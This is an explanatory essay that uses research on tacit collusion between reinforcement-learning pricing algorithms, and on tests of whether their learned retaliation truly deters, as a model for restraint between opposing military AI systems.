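# Tacit collusion between pricing algorithms as a model for deterrence between military AI systems

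## The comparison and the repeated-game theory behind it

In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to do so, because each expects its rivals to respond to a price cut. In explicit collusion, firms reach the same prices by meeting or writing to one another and agreeing on what to charge. In mutual deterrence, armed opponents refrain from attacking because each expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain from the attack. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as distinct from deterrence by denial, in which the defender makes an attack unlikely to succeed. Tacit collusion and deterrence by punishment both depend on the threat of a damaging response that nobody has to carry out if the arrangement works.

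In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs had no instructions to cooperate, no way to send messages and no prior knowledge of the market, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and then both raised their prices again. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the result as high prices backed by a mutual threat of price war. This suggests that two opposing military AI systems might learn restraint towards each other in the same way, even without a treaty and without their designers intending it.

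The programs in such experiments use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, records what each one earned, and increasingly repeats those that earned more. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on what the program has observed. The designers also choose a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much next period's payoff counts relative to this period's. At δ = 0, only the current period's payoff counts. At δ = 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues used, a profit one period away counts for 95 percent as much as the same profit today.

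High prices alone would not support the comparison with deterrence. A program may charge too much because it has failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Two military systems that held back only because they had not learned the advantage of attacking would stop holding back as soon as one of them learned it. Calvano and colleagues therefore use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment, and they looked for the punishment directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) offers another possible explanation, tracing cooperation between learning algorithms to a statistical linkage that arises when the algorithms are slow to discover the value of the competitive action. To the extent that this explains the pricing results, we can learn little about deterrence from them.

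No published work seems to make this exact comparison, so the argument has to draw on separate literatures. Economists who study pricing algorithms write about competition and antitrust law, while writers on military AI mostly ask how new tools alter deterrence between governments. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, considers how autonomy, speed and better prediction affect the credibility of threats. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the think tank CSIS, reports on wargames from 2023 in which 29 human players with long experience in national security chose the moves. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closer because it puts language models in the place of leaders in simulated nuclear crises, but those models reason in words, unlike the pricing algorithms.

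### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Collusion and deterrence are both already studied using the theory of repeated games. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's economics prize, discusses both colluding firms and nuclear-armed states. Its simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating means keeping the price high if the players are shops, or holding fire if they are armies. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), so in a single round both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 2.

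Repetition lets a player make tomorrow's behaviour depend on what the other does today. The plainest such strategy is the grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Call the per-period payoff from mutual cooperation C, the payoff from a one-off deviation D, and the payoff once both sides have gone over to competition N, with D greater than C and C greater than N. A player who cooperates for ever collects

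C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A player who deviates now collects D once and N in every later period:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The numerator is the gain from deviating, and the denominator is that gain plus C − N, the loss in each later period. With the payoffs above, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. The threat is also credible in the narrow sense that neither player can do better by dropping the punishment alone once it has begun, because mutual defection is already the equilibrium of a single round.

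A large gain from deviating raises the threshold. In his prize lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) describes a game in which one player, Rowena, can split a sum evenly, with 10 for each side, or take 100 and leave the other player, Colin, almost nothing. Colin can punish her, but then both get zero. Here D is 100, C is 10 and the payoff under punishment is 0, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.9. Aumann expresses the same limit in money, saying that cooperation is impossible if a dollar next year is worth less than 90 cents today. He compares the threat that deters Rowena to mutually assured destruction, the cold-war doctrine under which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

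Colin is more like a state under attack than a player in the prisoner's dilemma is, because he harms himself by punishing. If Rowena takes the 100 anyway, he has no interest in punishing her forever. In the solution Aumann worked out with Lloyd Shapley, Colin punishes Rowena only until her deviation has become unprofitable, and if he fails to punish her, she punishes him. This works in theory but is harder to picture between enemies, because the aggressor would have to punish the victim for not hitting back.

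### The threshold in a simulated market

The market that Calvano and colleagues simulated allows a calculation with less arbitrary numbers. Two identical firms each pay 1 to produce a unit. Customers may buy from either firm or from neither, and firm 1, charging p₁ while its rival charges p₂, sells the quantity

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

Its profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. If each firm maximises only its current profit, given the other's price, each charges about 1.473 and earns about 0.223 per period. If they maximise their joint profit, each charges about 1.925 and earns 0.338. If one firm stays at 1.925, the other maximises its profit for a single period by charging about 1.662, which earns it 0.412. So N is 0.223, C is 0.338 and D is 0.412, and the threshold is 0.074/0.189, or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put it at about 40 percent.

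Their programs used δ = 0.95, far above that level. At this discount factor, charging the monopoly price for ever is worth 6.75 to each firm, while deviating once and then facing permanent competition is worth about 4.65. The grim trigger is only a benchmark here, because the programs in the experiments never used it. They punished for a few periods and then restored high prices, and a milder punishment needs a higher δ to deter the same price cut.

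### What the folk theorem leaves open

A discount factor above the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not make it likely. When players do not discount the future, an infinitely repeated game can sustain in equilibrium any combination of average payoffs that the players could actually produce and that gives each player at least what the others can hold it down to. This general result is called the folk theorem. Similar results hold for players who discount the future but are patient enough.

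In the prisoner's dilemma above, the theorem allows many outcomes. The players may always cooperate, for 2 each, or always defect, for 1 each. They may take turns defecting, which averages 1.5 each. One player may even defect every second round while the other always cooperates, for averages of 2.5 and 1. In military terms, these outcomes include peace, endless war, and a lasting arrangement in which one side raids and the other tolerates it. The theorem does not select among them or cover learning. Calvano and colleagues point out that no general result guarantees that several learning programs will settle into stable behavior, let alone an equilibrium, so they had to check after each run what the programs had reached.

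Schelling's account of how people settle on one arrangement out of many is the older link between markets and war. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) uses the term tacit bargaining for bargaining in which communication is incomplete or impossible. Schelling had limited war in mind, but in the same passage he applies the idea to "limited competition", and he later suggests that the same analysis may apply to price leadership and even the stability of prices. He argues that tacit bargainers converge on whatever stands out. He asked people to imagine being one of two commanders, each of whom must send troops to a line on a map without consulting the other. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the troops would fight. On one side, 14 of 22 people drew their line exactly along the river on the map, as did 14 of 23 on the other.

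Schelling argues that limits in war have to differ in kind from the alternatives. Enemies can keep to "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises the question of how much and against whom. He thinks the same is true of restrained competition in general.

The pricing programs probably do not coordinate in this way. Schelling's players reason about what the other expects them to expect, drawing on shared maps, customs and round numbers, while a program that learns by trial and error has only its record of payoffs. Calvano and colleagues found that the exact form of coordination varied between runs, depending on how the two programs had interacted, which suggests that restraint learned against one opponent need not carry over to another. Schelling's argument shows that restraint without communication is a serious possibility in both fields, but it gives no reason to expect machines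 to reach it the way people do.

### From prices to force

The translation from markets to armed conflict runs as follows. A high price corresponds to a low level of force.

| In the market | Between armed opponents | In the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Price charged in each period | Level of force used in each period | |
| Both firms hold the high price | Both sides show restraint | C |
| One firm cuts its price | One side attacks | D |
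| Price war | Retaliation and the fighting that follows | N |
| Extra margin from high prices | Value of peace over continued fighting | C − N |
| One-period gain from undercutting | Gain from attacking first | D − C |

Tacit collusion harms customers by raising prices, and competition authorities would like to break it up, whereas successful restraint between armies benefits almost everyone.

More seriously, the table takes for granted that the armed encounter is a prisoner's dilemma. The Academy's paper describes two other games that may fit better. In the first, two countries dispute a territory and war is the worst outcome for both. If one of them mobilises, the other does best to give way, so a threat to fight back is one that the victim would rather not carry out, and it deters only if the victim can commit to it beforehand. (Where a country would sooner fight than accept the humiliation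 of backing down, the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma again.)

The other game is one of mutual distrust. Peace gives each side 4 and war gives each side 2, while a side that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3 and the neighbour gets 0. Neither side gains by breaking the peace, so there is no temptation for punishment to remove. But each side will attack if it thinks the other is about to, and a stronger threat may only add to that fear. Lonergan, following Schelling, lists reassurance among the requirements of deterrence, meaning that an opponent must believe it will not be punished if it complies. The nearest thing to reassurance in the pricing experiments is the programs' return to high prices after a price war.

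Even if the prisoner's dilemma is the right game, the comparison needs four conditions that markets meet more easily than armies do. One is that the encounter must repeat. A firm can set a new price every day, while a war may be the last time two governments deal with each other. The chance that the relationship will end lowers the effective δ, just as impatience does. If each encounter had an even chance of being the last, a δ of 0.95 would fall to an effective 0.475, which is still high enough to sustain cooperation in the simulated market but too low in the Academy's prisoner's dilemma.

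Each side must also see what the other does. Calvano and colleagues assume that every firm observes its rival's past prices exactly. They think this is reasonable for many online marketplaces, since Amazon, for example, lets sellers look up any product's current and past prices. Collusion can survive some delay in detection. If k periods pass before the rival notices a price cut and responds, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), and at δ = 0.95 a firm in the simulated market would have to go undetected for 19 periods for undercutting to be profitable. Armed forces, however, deliberately hide their moves, and Lonergan writes that the workings of AI systems are opaque even to the engineers who build them.

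The victim of a deviation must still be able to punish it. A firm whose rival undercuts it today can cut its own price tomorrow. But if an attack destroys the victim's means of retaliation, the attacker's later payoff no longer falls to N. If that payoff stays at C or above, no discount factor below 1 satisfies the inequality.

Finally, the systems need a way to learn. The pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in which they repeatedly cut prices at random and faced the consequences. Military systems could get that many trials only in simulation, where each side would probably train against its own model of the enemy's system rather than the actual system.

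## Two Q-learning algorithms that learn to price above competition

The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested use Q-learning, a simple and slow form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total discounted profit from taking that action in that situation and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The estimates start out wrong, and the program corrects them one cell at a time using the profits its choices earn.

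The researchers chose Q-learning because a few parameters describe it fully and because more powerful programs, such as those that play Go, share its basic design. They had little information about the software that firms use, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. The experiment shows that programs can learn to collude, but not how often they do so in practice.

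### The market and the learning rule

The programs set prices in the two-firm market described above. In its demand formula, the 2 is the quality of each product, the 4 sets how readily customers switch when prices differ, and the 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying from neither firm. Q-learning needs a finite list of actions, so each program chooses among 15 prices, evenly spaced about 0.039 apart. The lowest is 1.428, slightly below the competitive price of 1.473, and the highest is 1.970, slightly above the joint-monopoly price of 1.925.

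Each program's memory holds only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, or states, and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells in each program's table. One period of memory is enough for retaliation, because a program can set a low price in any state where its rival has just undercut it.

Suppose a program in state s charges price a, earns profit π and finds itself in state s′. It then changes one cell of its table:

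Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

The maximum is taken over the 15 prices a′ that the program could charge in the new state. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main runs, is the weight on new information. The rival affects this update only through the profit and the new state. The program does not model the rival as a player with its own aims.

A program that always chose the price with the highest Q-value might never discover a better one. In period t, each program therefore picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise picks the one with the highest Q-value. In the main runs β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the programs always choose at random at the start, about half the time after 173,000 periods, and just under 2 percent of the time after a million. Through random choice alone, a program visits each cell of its table about 20 times.

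A session stopped once neither program's best price in any of the 225 states had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. The researchers capped sessions at a billion periods, but nearly all settled sooner. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of parameters.

### One update in numbers

Before the first period, each cell holds the discounted profit that its price would earn against a rival who chose at random for ever. For the price 1.621 this works out at 6.244, whatever the state. The highest starting value in any row is 6.278, for the price 1.583. Suppose the program charges 1.621 in the first period while its rival happens to charge 1.776. It earns 0.354, so the new information is worth

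0.354 + 0.95 × 6.278 = 6.318,

and the cell moves to 0.85 × 6.244 + 0.15 × 6.318 = 6.255. Undercutting now looks slightly better than before.

A price cut can become unprofitable when the rival has learned to respond. Suppose both programs have settled at 1.776, where each earns 0.322 per period. The most profitable cut on the grid is still to 1.621, which earns 0.354, a gain of about 0.031. But if both programs then price at 1.544 for just one period, each earns 0.252. The discounted loss is about 0.067, more than twice the gain from the cut. A short and fairly mild punishment can therefore be enough to deter a cut.

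This changes the table through the second term in the brackets. The state that follows a price cut becomes less valuable, which lowers the Q-value of cutting. The program only needs to have earned lower profits after its own cuts often enough for the estimate to change, and no part of it needs to represent a threat.

### How high the prices went

Calvano and colleagues compare outcomes by the profit gain, which is the average profit after learning minus the competitive profit, divided by the difference between the monopoly and the competitive profit. A gain of 0 means competition and a gain of 100 percent means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the main runs it was 85 percent, roughly the gain when both firms charge 1.77.

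The two programs started out identical, but they ended up charging the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. In another 37 percent, each held a constant price but the two prices differed. The remaining sessions ended in price cycles, most of them two periods long. In about half of all sessions, each program's policy was an exact best response to the other's, at least along the path of prices they followed. Across all sessions, a program earned on average only 0.2 percent less profit than it would have with a best response, so an opponent who knew a trained program's policy could have gained very little by exploiting it.

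The high prices largely disappeared when retaliation was worthless or impossible, which is evidence that they did not come from a failure to discover undercutting. With δ at 0.35, a little below the threshold of 0.39 worked out above for the grim trigger, the profit gain fell to 16 percent. Even that figure overstates the collusion, because the competitive price is not on the grid, and rounding it up to the next available price would by itself produce a gain of about 12 percent. Programs without memory, which cannot tell whether the rival has just cut its price, also ended close to competition. Contrary to the theory, the gain rose again slightly as δ fell below 0.35. The researchers suspect that changing δ also changes how fast the programs effectively learn.

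In 2020 they thought a mathematical analysis of such programs was out of reach. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) has since derived conditions under which Q-learning with limited experimentation keeps prices above the competitive level, and a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge.

### The forced price cut

To test directly what stops a program from cutting its price, Calvano and colleagues froze the programs' policies by switching off learning and random exploration. Starting from the prices a pair had settled on, they forced one program to charge, for a single period, whatever price would earn it the most against the rival's current price. The rival kept following its learned policy, and the forced program returned to its own in the next period. The researchers tracked both programs until the prices settled again, then repeated the test with every other possible price cut.

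The most common shared price was 1.78. When the researchers forced one program in a pair that had settled there to cut its price, the rival lowered its own by about 13 percent, to 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. The forced program then moved to between 1.55 and 1.58, raising its price if it had been pushed down to 1.43 and cutting it again if it had been pushed only to 1.74. Both programs then returned to the shared price, usually within five to seven periods. The forced program lost an average of 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits, and more than 95 percent of the cuts that were best for a single period were unprofitable overall.

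The researchers read this as reward and punishment, and their best evidence is how the programs responded to small cuts. After a small cut, the forced program's price fell further, from 1.74 to about 1.55, and its rival's fell from 1.78 to about 1.54, before both recovered. If the programs had simply drifted back to a resting point, the forced program's price would have risen from 1.74 to 1.78. Its further drop also supports the researchers' reading because, when it regained control, the last price it had seen from its rival was still high, so it had no reason to go lower unless its policy already allowed for the rival's response. Across the different learning parameters, harsher responses also correlated with higher profits (0.76). However, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that strategies with no collusive content can produce the same price pattern.

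The programs learned to restart cooperation after a price cut, rather than punish it forever as the grim trigger does. Each program keeps trying prices at random during training, so a pair that punished forever would soon lock itself into low prices. In 92 percent of sessions, the pair returned to its usual prices from every one of the 225 states, including those in which both had cut. This property would be valuable between armies, where an accident or a misread order could otherwise start a war that neither side knows how to end. But the programs acquired it because accidents were constant during training, and systems trained without them would be less likely to learn it.

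### Harder markets

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in one way at a time. In every case in the table below, the average profit gain fell but stayed above the competitive level.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's unit cost is half the other's | 76% |
| One firm's unit cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
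| Demand varies at random, small shocks | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, larger shocks | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 prices to choose from | 70% |

The gain falls with more firms partly because of the learning method. Each algorithm needs a table of about 50,000 cells with three firms and over 750,000 with four, so the same amount of exploration visits each cell less often. With more exploration, the gain for three firms rose to about 75 percent. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was rare among three sellers and almost unknown among four.

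Unequal costs had less effect on collusion than the usual theory of cartels suggests, and the weaker firm gained more relative to its competitive profit. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, the ratio of actual to competitive profit was 44 percent higher for the high-cost firm than for its rival. So unequal strength need not rule out learned restraint, although the stronger side may have to accept terms that do not reflect its strength.

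In the runs with random demand, the programs set their prices without data on the state of demand. They still had each other's exact past prices, which made their task much easier than if they had needed to infer what the rival had done.

The results were weakest in the market that a firm entered and left at random, even though it stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 periods at a time. Fewer than one in ten sessions ended with each policy a best response to the other, punishments were mild, and many price cuts were profitable. An armed rivalry that third parties join and leave may resemble this market more than the stable duopoly.

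### Taking turns

*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) drops the assumption that rivals set prices simultaneously. Its two Q-learning programs take turns, so each price stays in force for two periods, and each program receives only the rival's current price as input. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Joint profit is highest when both firms charge 0.5, which earns each firm 0.125 per period.

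The update rule changes to fit the alternating moves. The new estimate is the sum of the profit earned now, δ times the profit earned after the rival has replied, and δ² times the best Q-value at the program's next turn. The rival's reply therefore affects the program's profit before the program can respond.

When the programs had few prices to choose from, they often settled into collusive equilibria sustained by rewards and punishments. With a finer grid of prices, they more often fell into cycles, in which the two programs undercut each other step by step until one returned to a high price and the undercutting resumed. These cycles were generally not equilibria, but their average prices stayed above Klein's competitive benchmark. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of this literature, suggests that a better learning method might help with fine grids, because Q-learning learns about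 each price separately, as if it were unrelated to its neighbours.

The grid's effect resembles Schelling's observation that enemies can keep to "no gas" more easily than to "some gas". Klein's result suggests that learned restraint is easier when the choices are few and distinct, even without shared expectations. A cycle of gradual escalation and sudden withdrawal would count as partial success in a market, but between armies each round would kill people.

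### How long the learning takes

Calvano and colleagues' sessions took between about 400,000 and several million periods. At one price change an hour, a year has 8,760 periods, so a million periods is about 114 years. The 100,000 unchanged periods that the stopping rule requires would alone take more than 11 years. Prices begin to rise well before a session ends, but the full pattern takes far longer to develop than any firm would wait.

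den Boer and colleagues explain why the process is so slow. While the rival still prices mostly at random, punishing it achieves nothing, because its next price does not depend on how anyone treated the last one. They worked this out for a simplified version of the game with only the competitive and the monopoly price. In their main run of it, the strategy of punishing a cut and later restoring the high price becomes a mutual best response only after about 12,300 periods, when random choice has fallen below 29 percent. Even then both programs have to try the high price in the same period by chance, and both have to learn its value before a stray experiment by either of them undoes the lesson.

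Shortening exploration does not solve the problem. When den Boer and colleagues made random choice fade ten times as fast, retaliation became viable after about 1,200 periods, but the share of pairs that learned a retaliating strategy dropped from 46 to 16 percent. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning reaches collusion only on timescales too long to matter to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, a profit 100 periods away is worth only 0.6 percent of the same profit today.

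Some learning methods need much less time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, put soft actor-critic programs into the same duopoly. Each program has two neural networks, one that estimates the value of prices (the critic) and one that chooses them (the actor). Prices are continuous, so each observation also adjusts the estimates for nearby prices, and the program learns how much to experiment in each state. It maximises average profit per period, with no discount factor. Frick ran 100 sessions of 50,000 periods each. If prices change hourly, one session takes a little under six years, a wait that a firm could conceivably accept.

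The faster programs were less reliable. Frick repeated the forced-cut test on each program with its networks frozen, and the cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases. When the cut was profitable, it typically raised profit by a few hundredths of a percent or less. In the runs that passed the test, the rival punished for one period and prices then rose gradually, much as with Q-learning. However, profit gains averaged only about 30 percent, ranging from 10 to 60. Frick puts the gain from drawing prices uniformly at random at 40 percent, so the average pair seems to have earned less than it would have with random prices.

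The 36 percent figure also does not measure learned punishment by itself. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41 percent of the forced cuts were unprofitable. Undercutting near the competitive price gains almost nothing, with or without a threat of punishment. By period 50,000, some pairs had come to charge high prices at which a forced cut was unprofitable.

Frick also mapped one run in detail and found two resting points, a high price and one near the competitive level. The pair returned to the high price after a small deviation, but a large one sent it to the low price, where it stayed. This is a less reassuring model for deterrence than most of the Q-learning pairs, which recovered from any deviation. Two military systems with policies like this pair's would recover from a skirmish, but a serious attack would leave them in lasting conflict. The result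 comes from a single run, although Frick reports that other runs also have one or two resting points.

Proximal policy optimisation, a different kind of reinforcement learning, was even faster, reaching profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. But these programs charged high prices whatever the rival did. They had not learned to retaliate, so an opponent could undercut them at will, even though their prices alone would make them look like the most successful colluders.

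### Meeting a new opponent

Calendar time would matter less if the programs could learn in simulation before they were used. A whole Q-learning session takes only a few seconds of computing. The Go program AlphaGo trained against itself for weeks before it faced professional players, and most of what it had learned carried over. Pricing is different because it requires coordination, and two programs trained with separate partners may have learned different ways to coordinate.

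Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, switching off random exploration but letting the programs continue to update their tables. The average profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. At first the programs kept trying prices that had worked with their old partners. As those prices failed, their Q-values fell and the programs switched to others. The profit gain then rose, and the new pairs settled at a somewhat lower level than the original pairs in less than a tenth of the original training time. With random exploration switched back on, they regained the original profit gain.

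So the programs kept some ability to reach an arrangement, but almost nothing of the arrangement itself. Two military systems trained in separate simulations would be in the same position as these new pairs when they met. Shops earn low profits for a while as their programs adjust, whereas armies would exchange attacks and reprisals until each system had learned what the other would punish. Even that adjustment would happen only if both systems were still learning. Faster methods may or may not transfer better, and Frick leaves rematching to future work.

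## Tests of whether the learned retaliation deters

The case for learned deterrence depends mainly on one experiment. Calvano and colleagues forced a trained program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival then lowered its own price, and the cut lost money. The experiment doesn't show whether the rival was responding to the cut in particular, or whether a program that planned several moves ahead would also lose money. Other economists have since examined both questions, mostly with Q-learning programs in the same market, and found weaker deterrence than the original experiment suggested.

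### The same price pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues used a two-price version of the game to show that the price pattern can appear without deterrence even in a very small market. If the only prices are a low, competitive price and a high, monopoly price, a program that remembers one period can face four situations. That allows 16 policies and 256 pairs of policies, few enough to check them all. At most three pairs are equilibria, meaning that each policy is a best response to the other: both programs always charge the low price, both use the grim trigger, or both use win-stay, lose-shift. A program using win-stay, lose-shift charges the high price if the two prices matched in the previous period, and the low price if they differed.

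Only the grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift punish a price cut. Of 1,000 simulated pairs, 41 percent ended with win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4 percent with the grim trigger. About 53 percent ended with policies that were not best responses to each other. Yet both programs were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, so many of the high prices came from pairs that were not in equilibrium.

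den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Firm A charges the low price only after a period in which A alone charged it. Firm B charges the low price only after a period in which, again, A alone charged it. Otherwise both charge the high price. If someone forces A to cut, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then both return to the high one. A earns 0.368 during the cut and 0.223 in the period after it, instead of 0.338 in each, so it loses at any discount factor above 0.265. This looks like a cut, a punishment and a reconciliation. But A never responds when B cuts, so B could charge the low price for ever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338.

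Forcing a price cut on B as well would have revealed this pair's weakness. With 15 prices, such a weakness can occur in far more places, and the number of possible policy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can check them one by one.

### Tests on frozen pairs

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars followed price rises as well as cuts. They also found that programs may settle on outcomes worse than competition and punish deviations from them. They accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, but human cartels are not usually thought to work this way.

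Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this test and several others on a single large population of programs. They trained 1,024 pairs in Calvano and colleagues' market for two million periods each and then froze the policies. The trained pairs' prices averaged 0.668 on a collusion index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the joint-monopoly price. The original forced-cut result held up. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 98 percent of pairs returned to their usual prices or price cycle, after 4.7 periods on average.

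When one program was then forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, typically from about 1.78 to about 1.51, before both returned to their normal prices. A military system with a similar policy would respond to a withdrawal in the same way as an attack.

The response could still deter price cuts, since deterrence requires only that a cut lead to losses. Win-stay, lose-shift also reacts to any difference in prices, whichever firm caused it. But the programs do not seem to have learned anything as specific as "punish undercutting".

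The direction of the forced change makes little difference because of how two frozen policies interact. Together they turn each pair of last-period prices into exactly one pair of new prices. There are only 225 possible price pairs, so the sequence must eventually repeat, either at constant prices or in a cycle. Mathematicians call the repeating pattern an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it its basin. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies, or 89 percent, there was one attractor and its basin contained all 225 states. Such a pair returns to its usual prices after any forced change, whether a cut or a rise. Calvano and colleagues had taken nearly the same property as a sign that their programs had learned to restart cooperation.

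Training does make the pairs return to their earlier prices more often and sooner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers instead of learned values, the pairs returned in 70 percent of trials and took 14 periods on average. Trained pairs returned in 99 percent of trials and took about five periods.

A single attractor is not evidence against deterrence, though. Two programs that both use win-stay, lose-shift also return to the high price from every state, and den Boer and colleagues count that pair as a genuine punishment equilibrium. We therefore cannot tell from the return to high prices whether the programs deter each other, and need to know how much a program earns by deviating.

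Another test paired each of the 2,048 programs with a scripted opponent that played the grim trigger, starting from the cooperative price. A program could sustain cooperation by leaving its price unchanged, but 77 percent undercut the opponent within four periods and faced competitive prices from then on. The average collusion index against nine different scripted opponents was 0.155, and it was only 0.22 even against an opponent that always charged the monopoly price.

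The programs were frozen, so they could not learn from the grim trigger's punishment, and they had never before played an opponent that punished forever. The result is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave after more training. It does show that they had not learned a general lesson about retaliation that they could apply to a new opponent.

Training did not produce a clear threat, although a table with a single period of memory can hold one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two punishing policies by hand in a table of the same size. The first charged the competitive price only while the rival's last price was below a threshold. The second was a grim trigger, which used the program's own last price as a record that punishment had begun. Against a rival that undercut for five periods, the first policy punished for exactly five periods and the second never stopped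 punishing.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared the price each program set in response to its rival's last price with the price that would maximise current profit. The two were weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.18. This is weaker evidence than the other tests provide, because a program that punishes would be expected to give up some current profit.

### One price cut and the best available plan

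The profit calculations are the most direct evidence on deterrence. On average, a forced one-period price cut raised the program's profit by 0.035 in that period, but the low prices that followed cost it 0.208 after discounting, for a net loss of 0.173. The cut lost money in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92 percent. Two programs that both charge 1.776 earn 0.322 each per period, or about 6.44 each in total after discounting at δ = 0.95. The net loss is a little under 3 percent of that total, close to what Calvano and colleagues found.

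In this experiment, however, the program makes one forced move and then goes back to its learned policy. A program that wanted to exploit its rival could choose every later price afresh. Because the rival's policy is frozen, its price b(s) in each state s is known, and finding the best plan becomes a problem for a single decision-maker. If V(s) is the most that the program can earn from state s onwards, then

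V(s) = max over a of [π(a, b(s)) + δ V(a, b(s))],

where a is the program's own price, π is its profit, and the pair (a, b(s)) is the next state. There is one such equation for each of the 225 states, and solving them together gives the exact best plan.

| | One forced cut, then the learned policy | Best plan against the frozen rival |
|---|---|---|
| Prices the program chooses freely | None | All |
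| Average effect on discounted profit | Loss of 0.173 | Gain of 17.5% |
| How often the program can gain | 78 of 1,024 pairs | 1,924 of 2,048 programs |

The median gain from the best plan was 16.2 percent, and the largest was 93.7 percent. Only one pair had both programs already playing a best response.

A gain of 17.5 percent on a total of 6.44 is about 1.13, more than thirty times the immediate gain from a single price cut. It is also more than a program could gain from a rival that never reacted. Against a rival that stayed at 1.776, the best price on the grid earns 0.354 per period, only 10 percent more than 0.322. So the best plans probably do more than avoid punishment. They seem to use the rival's responses to lead it into states where it charges more than usual.

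This is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which the programs seemed to lose very little by not playing exact best responses. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two calculations measure different things. As they read it, the 2020 calculation tested whether a program could gain by changing one price, at its usual state, and then following its learned policy. A program can pass that test and still be exploitable if the later steps of a profitable plan occur in states the pair does not normally visit.

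Some of the difference comes from training. The large population trained for a fixed time, with a restart from a random state every 10,000 periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without restarts, to the original stopping rule, a one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, and the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few for a reliable estimate of the usual gain. Settling the matter would require running both calculations on the same frozen policies. Until then, it is doubtful whether an opponent who knew a trained program's policy could gain as little as the 2020 figures imply.

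In military terms, the frozen pairs would deter a single raid followed by a return to normal conduct, but not a campaign planned by an opponent who had worked out how the system responds.

### Why the programs do not find the better plan

Much of this pattern results from how the programs explore. After a million periods, a program following the original schedule picks two random prices in a row only about once in 3,000 periods. Its training therefore includes many isolated cuts followed by normal play, but few longer deviations. Most of what it learned about unusual states probably comes from early in training, when its rival was still choosing at random and could not retaliate.

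Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest interpreting the result as a self-confirming equilibrium, but have not proved that it is one. In this kind of equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, each player's beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens but may be wrong about what would happen if someone behaved differently. A player might therefore do better by deviating, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium.

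If their account is right, coordination should weaken when the programs have more prices to choose from, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. The average collusion index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

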